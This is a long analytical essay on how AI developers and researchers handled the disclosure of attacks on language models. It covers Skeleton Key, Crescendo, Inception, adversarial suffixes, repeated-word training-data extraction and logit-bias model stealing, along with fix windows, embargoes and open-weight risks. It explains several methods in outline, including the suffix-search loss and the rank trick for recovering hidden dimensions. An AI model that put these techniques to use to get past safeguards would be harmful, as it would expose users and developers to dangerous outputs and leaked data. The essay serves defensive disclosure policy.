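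Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, found the attack partly by luck. He said in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that he came across it on a Sunday evening while asking Llama 3 about its guidelines. He assumed that Meta had left a gap in its safety training, but the same approach also worked on models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, sometimes with a small change. Since he found the attack in a casual conversation, other people probably could too.

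Microsoft wrote that it had shared the research with the affected companies before publication so that they could decide how to respond. It did not name them, but judging by its list of models, they were Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Testing began in April, and ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* dates the report to 26 June, so the companies had less than three months' notice.

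The other companies may have had much less notice, because the June report was not the first public account. Russinovich had briefly covered the attack, under the name Master Key, in a talk at Microsoft's Build conference. By 7 June a blogger was recommending the talk to readers (kurtsh, *Inside AI Security with Mark Russinovich*, 2024). In the podcast, released on 19 June, Russinovich explained the attack in enough detail for a listener to try it. Microsoft did not specify whether it had warned the other companies before the talk or only before the written report, and a warning after the talk would not really have been advance notice.

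Microsoft gave more detail about its own fixes. It updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and used Prompt Shields, a filter for incoming prompts, to detect the attack on models Azure manages. Azure also offers other companies' models, and the filter is on by default for models Azure runs as a service. Microsoft could therefore protect some users of competitors' models without waiting for the competitors to act. It had no such control over models on their developers' own services or over downloaded copies of Llama 3.

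Microsoft also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its free tool for testing AI systems. Companies that had received no warning could then quickly check their own products, but attackers also got a working version.

Microsoft did not report what any other developer fixed. The only clue about what happens after such a warning comes from Crescendo, another jailbreak that Russinovich helped to discover. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually leads the model to forbidden material by referring back to the model's own answers, so a filter that checks each message separately may miss it. Microsoft wrote earlier in 2024 that it had quickly shared this attack with other companies and had adapted its own filters to read the whole conversation. In the June podcast, Russinovich said that all the major models he had tried were still vulnerable to it. This suggests that the warning had not led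 to complete fixes, though his remark was not a systematic test. He also said that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed" in current models because it is inherent in how they work.

### How the two disclosures compare

| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Skeleton Key |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Unnamed developers and academics | Unnamed affected companies, probably six |
| Date of notice | Before 2 April 2024 | Before 26 June 2024, but possibly after a public talk |
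| Finder's own fixes | Some in place, others in progress | Prompt filter on Azure, updates to Copilot |
| Fixes reported by the finder at other companies | None | None |
| Published material | Method, measurements, successful and failed defences | Method, list of affected models, testing tool |

Anthropic published much better evidence about its attack than Microsoft did. Another developer could use the power law to estimate how a longer context window would affect the risk, and could see which defences had failed. Microsoft's account was more useful for working out who was affected, because Microsoft named the models and tested them on direct requests for dangerous material.

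Developers probably needed different amounts of notice before the two attacks were published. Skeleton Key depends on a recognisable step, asking the model to revise its guidelines, so a company with a prompt filter could start by looking for that request. Many-shot jailbreaking prompts are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones, so a developer would need more time to test a defence. However, the attack was also simple enough that others might find it soon.

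Both companies had a self-interested reason to share their findings, because a developer that warns its competitors can expect to need warnings from them too. Skeleton Key worked against Claude 3 Opus, among other models, so Anthropic probably received a warning within three months of publishing its own attack.

But these warnings did not become a consistent practice, even at Microsoft. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* described an attack that resembles a very short version of many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker inserts an invented assistant message into the conversation history, then accepts the offer it contains. This works because many services rely on the user's software to send back the earlier conversation and barely check whether it is genuine. Microsoft reported success against most leading AI systems, almost a year after Anthropic published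 its work on invented conversations.

Microsoft suggested that developers keep the conversation history on their own servers, as ChatGPT and Copilot already did, or add a cryptographic signature that would expose any changes. Neither measure would fully stop many-shot jailbreaking, because an attacker can write the invented exchanges as ordinary text inside a single message. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can also bypass such checks. Microsoft's post includes a tool for reproducing the attack but, unlike the reports on Crescendo and Skeleton Key, does not mention warning the other developers in advance.

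## Two extraction attacks held back for ninety days

Nobody outside the 2024 briefings could tell how long the recipients had to respond. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities gave much fuller dates for two attacks that extract information from a model, because they followed the software practice of waiting 90 days before publishing. The first attack, published on 28 November 2023, got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data. The second, published on 11 March 2024, recovered part of the internals of several OpenAI models and would also have worked on Google's PaLM-2. Both teams included employees of Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI.

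### How ChatGPT came to recite its training data

A language model memorises some passages of the web text it first learns from, and its later training as an assistant mostly stops it from reproducing them. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attacker could extract some of these passages by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. Most of that was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the training data.

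The researchers offer only a tentative explanation. Developers join many training documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. A long run of one token may have a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, the internal signals for a repeated token came to resemble those for the marker that opens a document. But LLaMA did not then emit training data, so this is at most part of the explanation.

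OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues collected nine terabytes of web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched that text. With ordinary prompts, 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output was memorised. The attack made the rate about 150 times higher. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte with a larger budget, but they assumed that ChatGPT's memorised text runs out at the same rate as a much smaller model's.

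The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people. The team found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent of the outputs they checked for it. They could confirm a match only with text already on the public web, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT was also leaking private material.

### What OpenAI did with its ninety days

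The team's web post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July the team discovered that the output matched text in a public training dataset. The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published exactly 90 days later.

The trigger was already partly public by the time OpenAI received the draft. In early August, several other researchers had found the same behaviour and at least one had posted about it, but they did not recognise the output as training data. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) recounts that Dropbox's security team found in April 2023 that repeated characters could make ChatGPT ignore its instructions. The team published the finding that summer, but mistook the strange answers for hallucinations. The embargo therefore protected the knowledge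 that the output was training data more than it protected the method of getting it.

Nasr's team also sent drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA, and the paper also mentions OPT. The team believed that the repeated-word attack worked only on ChatGPT, but older and simpler techniques already extracted memorised text from the open models. With the warning, their makers could at least take more care with the next model.

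It is unclear whether OpenAI had a fix in place on the day of publication. Nasr and colleagues thanked the company for helping to mitigate the flaw and judged it safe to publish, but did not describe any change. Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that OpenAI was filtering prompts with repeated tokens by the time the paper came out, and in another that it started afterwards. The earliest blocked request they show is from 4 January 2024. After publication, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a breach of its rules.

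The filter was too narrow because it blocked only repeats of a single token. Nasr and colleagues had reported that repeating words made of several tokens never triggered the attack. In January 2024, Dropbox found that repeating some two-token sequences did, and used them to extract memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It told OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked Dropbox to wait 90 days, but had a wider filter running by 29 January and let Dropbox publish on 19 March. OpenAI's first filter covered roughly what the paper had described, so a developer that receives a warning should also test the variants that the finder reported as not working.

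Nasr's team had predicted this kind of problem. Its post distinguishes an exploit, such as the repeated word, from the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model memorises text and can be made to stop acting as an assistant. A filter blocks only the exploit. Two years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that the original attack no longer worked but the general problem remained. The researchers also extracted 23 passages from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a version of the attack. A second method, which used OpenAI's service for customising models, extracted training text in more than 23 per cent of attempts, and they expected it to be harder to block.

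### Working out a model's size from its answers

The second attack appears in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary requests to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs query a model, to work out facts that the company kept secret. This is not a jailbreak, because it doesn't obtain forbidden text.

Before a model picks its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, which gives a rough idea of how large the model is. The model's final layer then turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are far more scores than numbers in the hidden state. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192.

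Suppose a toy model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its final layer is a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). For a hidden state (a, b), this layer outputs the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b, and the attacker sees only these four numbers.

| | Hidden state (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
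| Answer 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every later row will also be a mixture of the first two, because every hidden state is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). If the four scores were unrelated, there could be up to four independent rows. This model never produces more than two, so the attacker can conclude that its hidden dimension is 2.

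The same holds at any size. If the columns of a matrix Q are the answers and the columns of H are the hidden states behind them, then

Q = W · H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

where h is the hidden dimension and the rank is the number of independent columns. With enough varied prompts, the rank almost always reaches h and stops there. Rounding errors blur the result slightly, so the team looked for the point where further answers add almost nothing new. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, this gave 2,047.

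The attacker can also recover W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, because applying the inverse matrix to the hidden states cancels that multiplication and leaves the scores unchanged.

No commercial API the team knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities, a rescaled version of the scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, compare them with a fifth token and subtract the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full set of relative scores.

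The team tested five OpenAI models, the only commercial ones for which it had permission:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

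OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data. It saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Much less was at stake than with a universal jailbreak, so a three-month wait was easier to accept.

### Who heard about it, and what they changed

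In a web post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team writes that it sent its warnings in December 2023. It warned every service it knew to be vulnerable, and several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. It named only OpenAI and Google as affected. Anthropic's models were not exposed because Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and the team did not say whether it had warned Anthropic anyway.

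Warning companies that seemed safe from the attack was probably worth the added risk of a leak, since a company that knew about it could avoid adding the setting that made it possible. The ChatGPT attack is another reason to warn such companies. The team thought that attack was specific to one model, but a version of it later worked on Gemini.

The paper lists several possible defences, including removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores and redesigning the final layer. OpenAI and Google both chose a milder one, limiting customers' ability to use logit bias and log probabilities together. The attack remained possible, but the team estimated that this made it about ten times as expensive. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer worked out that since 3 March the setting still affected which tokens the model chose, but no longer affected the log probabilities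 that the API returned.

Some customers lost a feature they used. The developer in that thread had relied on logit bias to measure the probability of a few chosen tokens, and the change broke the code. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noted that OpenAI now returned 20 log probabilities instead of five. Zhang, Rando and colleagues later showed, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, that 20 log probabilities from a single request reveal the number format a model uses for its calculations. The format is a minor secret, but the API still leaked information after one route was closed.

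### A second team finds the flaw

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes nearly the same attack. The three University of Southern California researchers collected their data from OpenAI's API in February 2024, while the companies that Carlini's team had warned were still preparing their changes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Carlini's team realises that an idea it had in 2020 would work on commercial APIs |
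| November 2023 | The team builds a working attack |
| December 2023 | The team warns OpenAI, Google and other services |
| 1–19 February 2024 | Finlayson and colleagues collect data from gpt-3.5-turbo |
| By 3 March 2024 | Google changes its API |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its API |
| 11 March 2024 | Carlini's team publishes *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* |
| 14 March 2024 | Finlayson and colleagues publish their paper |

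This "remarkable case of simultaneous discovery", as Finlayson and colleagues call it, is less surprising than it sounds, because the discovery only required combining two known results. Researchers had known for years that a model's scores occupy a smaller space than the size of the vocabulary suggests, and in 2023 others had published a way to recover full outputs using logit bias.

The second team had no help from OpenAI. The API gave varying answers to identical requests, so the team devised a method that could handle the variation. Its measurements pointed to a hidden dimension of at most 4,600 to 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The team guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the estimate up. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold this kind of number, and an estimate of it was public three days after that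 team's paper. But the two teams tested different versions of the model, so OpenAI's confirmation of the first team's figures does not confirm this estimate.

The embargo held partly by luck. Finlayson and colleagues had their data by 19 February. If they had posted a short account the next day, OpenAI's API would have been open to a published attack for almost two weeks. They had not promised to wait, and they did not consider the leak especially dangerous. They argued that it was more useful than harmful, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly changed its model. Codenomicon reported Heartbleed after finding it independently of the first discoverer, but a finder who sees no serious harm in a flaw has less reason to report it.

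Secrecy also hurt the defenders. Finlayson and colleagues found a shortcut that Carlini's team had not described. Once an attacker has mapped the space of possible answers, each further full answer takes about one twenty-fifth as many requests on a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. This weakens a defence that relies on making the attack expensive. OpenAI could have taken the shortcut into account before 3 March if the teams had known of each other's work.

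Carlini and colleagues cite the second discovery as evidence that malicious actors could have found the flaw as well. That is plausible, but both teams were specialists who knew the same research. Their overlap shows that other experts were likely to find the attack, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary criminals would.

### Did the changes give the attack away?

OpenAI's change was a good clue to the attack, since it separated the two features that the attack combined. It came eight days before the paper and, like the Linux patches before Spectre, was visible to anyone who used the software. A specialist might have asked what OpenAI was trying to protect and worked backwards to the attack.

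The change did not help Finlayson and colleagues, who had finished collecting data two weeks earlier. The developers on OpenAI's forum treated it as a fault or a nuisance, and the one who connected it with the attack linked to the published paper. There is no sign that anyone reconstructed the attack from the change alone.

The timing limited the damage a clue could do. Google and OpenAI appear to have changed their APIs within days of each other, so someone who worked out the attack from one company's change could not have used the cheap version on the other's API for long. If Google had acted in December and OpenAI in March, the clue would have been useful for months.

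### Why the deadline suited the second attack better

A company that runs its own API can fix a flaw in it on a chosen day without retraining the model, and whoever found it can check that the fix works. The hard part is deciding which customers to inconvenience, which a company can easily put off until a deadline forces it to choose. By the team's account, both companies acted only when the 90 days had run out, which suggests that the timing depended more on the deadline than on the engineering. OpenAI needed only five days to extend its filter after Dropbox's report.

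The ChatGPT attack fits this pattern only in part. OpenAI could add a filter within 90 days, but the memorised text was still in the model. Removing it would mean training a new model on more carefully prepared data, and even that might not be enough. Among the open models in the study, removing duplicate documents from the training data only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text. The open models that had already been released could not be fixed, however long publication was delayed.

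Waiting longer would not have solved this, since the underlying problem was still there in 2025. Nasr and colleagues also published to warn other developers against training models on private data without strong safeguards. Those developers could act on the warning immediately, whether or not OpenAI had finished its filter.

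## The 2023 adversarial suffix attack and open-weight models

Attackers can use an open-weight model to prepare attacks on other companies' products. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind demonstrated this on 27 July 2023. They ran an automated search on small downloadable models to find strings of text that weakened refusals when added to a harmful request. The strings also weakened refusals in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The researchers gave the companies only a few days' warning.

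### How the search finds a suffix

Earlier jailbreaks mostly came from people trying out clever wording. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with a program that adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, after a harmful request. The program adjusts the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that starts this way usually goes on to answer, so the program can find a working suffix without being given the content of a harmful answer.

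The program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

P is the probability that the model begins its answer by accepting the request. If a suffix raises P from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, L falls from about 9.2 to 0.7.

Trying every possible suffix would take far too long, so the program uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect L, to pick promising replacements. It tests a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats this hundreds of times. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, so the attacker needs an open-weight model to find the suffix, but not to use it.

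To find suffixes that worked widely, the team summed L over 25 harmful requests and more than one model. It used two sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and for one suffix it also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. It then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on closed models.

| Target | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes |
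|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The suffix from the more varied set of source models worked far better on Claude 1 but slightly worse on GPT-4. Running the search for too long overfitted the suffix to the source models, so it worked less often on others. The figures for PaLM-2 are somewhat high by comparison because the team tried each request on it eight times.

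### Three days' notice

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The paper came out on a Thursday, and Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard earlier that week, so they probably had three days' notice at most. Metz did not say when Meta heard. Meta's Llama 2 was the only open model from these four companies that the team had attacked. The team did not mention warning the makers of Vicuna, Guanaco or Falcon.

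The researchers published their method and code. Metz wrote that they held back some suffixes to limit misuse, but this can't have achieved much, since anyone who ran the code could make new ones.

Three days was enough time for the companies to block the exact attacks in the paper, but not such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, made this point to Wired, according to Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*. He gave Wired new strings for ChatGPT and Bard and said the team had thousands.

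Even the narrow fix was incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison tried a published string on ChatGPT on the day the paper came out, and it worked (Willison, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* described the companies' measures as preliminary.

A longer fix window would probably not have produced a general defence. Zou and colleagues pointed out that researchers had failed for about a decade to find a practical defence against similar attacks on image recognition, and that filters meant to detect such attacks had "universally failed". Anthropic's safety classifiers have since done much better than one would expect from that history, but the company described the first of them in 2025, later than any embargo could have lasted. Still, a few weeks would have let the companies run the code against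 their own models and check that the published strings no longer worked.

Publication led other researchers to work on both jailbreaks and defences, which Zou, Wang and colleagues later described as a "gold rush" of research in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Publication helped both attackers and defenders, as it did with many-shot jailbreaking.

### Do attacks built on open models still transfer?

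Recent studies still find that suffixes transfer between models, but a fixed suffix looks much less reliable against stronger closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved method of searching for suffixes, run on Vicuna. The resulting suffix worked on 82 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. All of these targets are old, so the result is weak evidence about current models protected by classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also found transfer, but success varied with the model, the request and the suffix.

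*Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes transferred much less well between a base model and lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so even a small change to a model can break a suffix. More worryingly, *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a public base model's internal representations of prompts could predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that had not been examined. The paper then uses those signals to build better attacks.

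These findings are probably compatible. A suffix fitted to one model's quirks breaks easily, but an attacker who looks for weaknesses shared by a whole model family can expect some of them to survive fine-tuning.

An attacker can also make an open model more like the target by training it on the target's answers. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. They suggested testing this by training imitations of other models, and Angell and colleagues later did much the same with open models as the targets. One round of training on answers to 52,000 harmless instructions was enough to improve transfer. A developer that monitors accounts would see nothing suspicious in those instructions except perhaps their number.

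The 2023 suffixes are mostly of historical interest, but open-weight models are still useful for developing attacks. Developers of closed models therefore have a reason to want warnings about attacks on open models, including models made by companies they have no dealings with.

### Why an embargo protects open-weight models poorly

An embargo is useful if the developer can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as irreversible, because the developer can't recall the copies. An attacker has a reason to keep an old copy when a safer version comes out.

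Someone who runs a private copy of a model may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove the refusals. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes many open models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it overcame the model's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Keeping a jailbreak for such a model secret does almost nothing to stop a malicious person who has a copy of the model.

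Secrecy matters more to companies that build products on open models and want the safeguards to work. Suppose a bank runs its customer service chatbot on an open model. Customers can send the chatbot text but can't change its parameters, so a jailbreak lets a malicious customer bypass safeguards they couldn't otherwise remove. The bank may also use a modified version of the model that inherits weaknesses from the original, and the original developer may not know this version exists.

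Rediscovery is also harder to notice. Someone who attacks a hosted model has to send it requests, which the developer can log. With a copy of the weights, they can spend weeks running a search like the one from 2023 on a private machine. The developer therefore can't assume the attack is still secret because there is no suspicious traffic.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 study of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could likewise compare two versions of an open model to learn which attacks still work on old copies.

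### What developers and hosts can still fix

How much anyone can repair depends on who runs the copy.

| Who runs the copy | Possible fix | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Replace the model, add classifiers, suspend accounts | New variants of the attack |
| A cloud host | The same, for every customer it serves | The host may not know or may not act |
| A company with its own product | Install a new version or add a filter | The company may have modified the model |
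| A malicious user | None | The user controls the copy |

Hosts and companies can add a filter without retraining the model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether defenders can use transfer to their advantage. In its example, a jailbreak written for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also worked on a model with only 125 million parameters. A host could therefore test incoming prompts on small models first and block any that produce harmful answers.

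The developer can make deeper changes in its next release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the initial training data prevents misuse more robustly. A jailbreak can't easily extract knowledge that the model never had. Unlearning instead tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after training while preserving its useful abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved technical challenges in this area.

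A developer can't do this kind of work in a short fix window. But a warning is very valuable to a developer about to release another model, who can still delay the release. A finder should therefore ask about upcoming releases before choosing a publication date.

### Whom to warn

There is little guidance on whom to warn in advance about an attack on an open-weight model. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists vulnerability disclosure, which it describes as telling users about a flaw, among the measures available after release. But a popular model may have thousands of deployers, and sending the attack to all of them would in effect publish it. A better starting point is Intel's rule for Meltdown and Spectre, which was to inform only companies that could help protect users.

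Researchers should normally warn the developer first, since it can test related models and prepare a new version. Large cloud hosts should come next, because one host can filter attacks for many customers at once, as Microsoft did on Azure for Skeleton Key. The drawback is that some hosts also build competing models.

Model repositories, the sites where people download weights, have less use for details of how the attack works. They need to know when the notice is coming so they can put a warning on a model's page or direct people to a newer version, but they can't change copies that people already have.

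Large users, such as banks and hospitals, could add filters to their own products, but there are many of them, and each protects only its own systems. Most should probably hear about the attack on the day of publication, when the developer can also give them a tested filter or a new version. A company whose product could cause serious harm if someone jailbroke it might need to hear earlier.

Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak, and the benefit of telling more falls quickly once the largest hosts know. A finder can limit the risk by giving recipients different amounts of detail. A host can install a filter supplied by the developer without seeing a working attack, much as Cloudflare protected its customers from Heartbleed while knowing almost nothing about the bug. The host would then have to trust that the developer had tested the filter properly.

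### How far open models trail closed ones

A jailbreak of a closed model is most dangerous while that model can do something that no open model can. Once an open model catches up, a criminal can remove the open model's safeguards and has less need for the jailbreak. How much an embargo can protect people therefore depends partly on how far the closed model is ahead of open ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding when a public closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI, looked at the gap in hacking ability, as AISI had done a few months earlier.

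| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, for the best American open model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |

The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, across 17 benchmarks in total. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

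By Raschka's measure, a 90-day embargo starting on a closed model's release day would end at about the time an open model matched its general ability. By Barry's estimate, the embargo would cover about half the time an open model takes to match it at hacking. If the jailbreak is found months after the release, less of the closed model's lead remains to protect. But the developer will probably have released a stronger model by then, and keeping the attack secret still has value if it works on that model too.

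### Should publication wait for copies that nobody can fix?

Some argue that researchers who find an attack should delay publishing it or leave out details, because a published attack will keep working on old copies of a model indefinitely. Details matter most to people with little skill, who could paste in a string but couldn't run the search that produced it or fine-tune a model themselves. Zou and colleagues partly accepted this reasoning when they withheld some of their suffixes.

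The opposing view is that waiting gains little, because the old copies will be just as vulnerable when the embargo ends. Zou and colleagues argued for full disclosure, saying that their technique was simple, resembled earlier work and was within reach of any dedicated team. They thought publication would add little harm at first because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, but they expected the risks to grow as models began to take actions on their own.

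Their results partly support the claim that others could have found the attack. An older search method, AutoPrompt, matched theirs on Vicuna, where both succeeded on 98 per cent of new requests. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded on only 35 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the new method. The team did not test whether AutoPrompt's suffixes transferred to closed models, so it is unclear how close anyone else was to the full attack.

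A similar disagreement arose in 2026 over access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open models had come close enough to Mythos that debating whether to restrict it was pointless. AISI saw the remaining gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. AISI's argument, like the argument for an embargo on a jailbreak, is more persuasive if defenders use that time.

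Copies that attackers already have should not determine the publication date, because no delay would be long enough to fix them. Operators of hosted models and commercial products can add a defence within weeks or months, so it makes sense to wait for the developer and the largest hosts to do so, then publish the mechanism and the defences that work.

Releasing working code is a separate decision. The case for withholding it is strongest when an attack also works on closed models that have no general defence. This was true in July 2023, when Zou and colleagues released their code within days of warning the companies.

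## CERT/CC's 2025 notice to seven AI companies

In the AI cases of 2023 and 2024, whoever found the attack also chose which developers to warn. In March 2025, a coordinator, CERT/CC, took over that job. CERT/CC, which the chip makers had left out of the Spectre embargo, warned seven AI companies about two jailbreaks and published a notice on 25 April. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists the date of each company's warning, so anyone can check whether competitors were given equal time. Earlier finders had given at most a single date for all their warnings.

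David Kuszmar reported one of the jailbreaks, which he called Inception. The attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the model acts as if it had no safeguards. Jacob Liddle reported the other, in which the attacker asks the model how it should not reply and then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. Almost identical wording worked on every affected service. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought the number of affected services raised the risk.

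### Between 17 and 50 days' notice

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Jailbreaks that worked | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Both | 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Inception only | None |
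| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Both | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | Unknown | Both | None |

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. In its guidance for companies, it counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them. Counted from 6 March, the period ended on Sunday 20 April, so the first five companies got slightly more than the standard time. Meta got a week less than the standard, and X got four weeks less.

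This looks unfair to X, but there are several innocent explanations. One is that CERT/CC may not have known in early March that Grok was affected. People who find a flaw often test only the services they use, and further tests may have added Meta and X to the list later. This explanation is weaker because trying the same wording on another chatbot takes minutes, so a coordinator that suspected a widespread flaw could have tested every major service before sending the first warning.

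CERT/CC may also have had trouble reaching the right people. It shares reports through its online platform, VINCE, and according to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, a company without an account can't view reports or take part. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting flaws. X is a large company with a security team, so this explanation is less convincing for X than for small developers.

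CERT/CC had no good way to make up for the late notice to X. Giving X the full 45 days would have moved publication to 23 May. The first five companies would then have kept the secret for 78 days, leaving more time for a leak or an independent discovery. CERT/CC negotiates dates with companies that ask, but there is no public sign that X asked.

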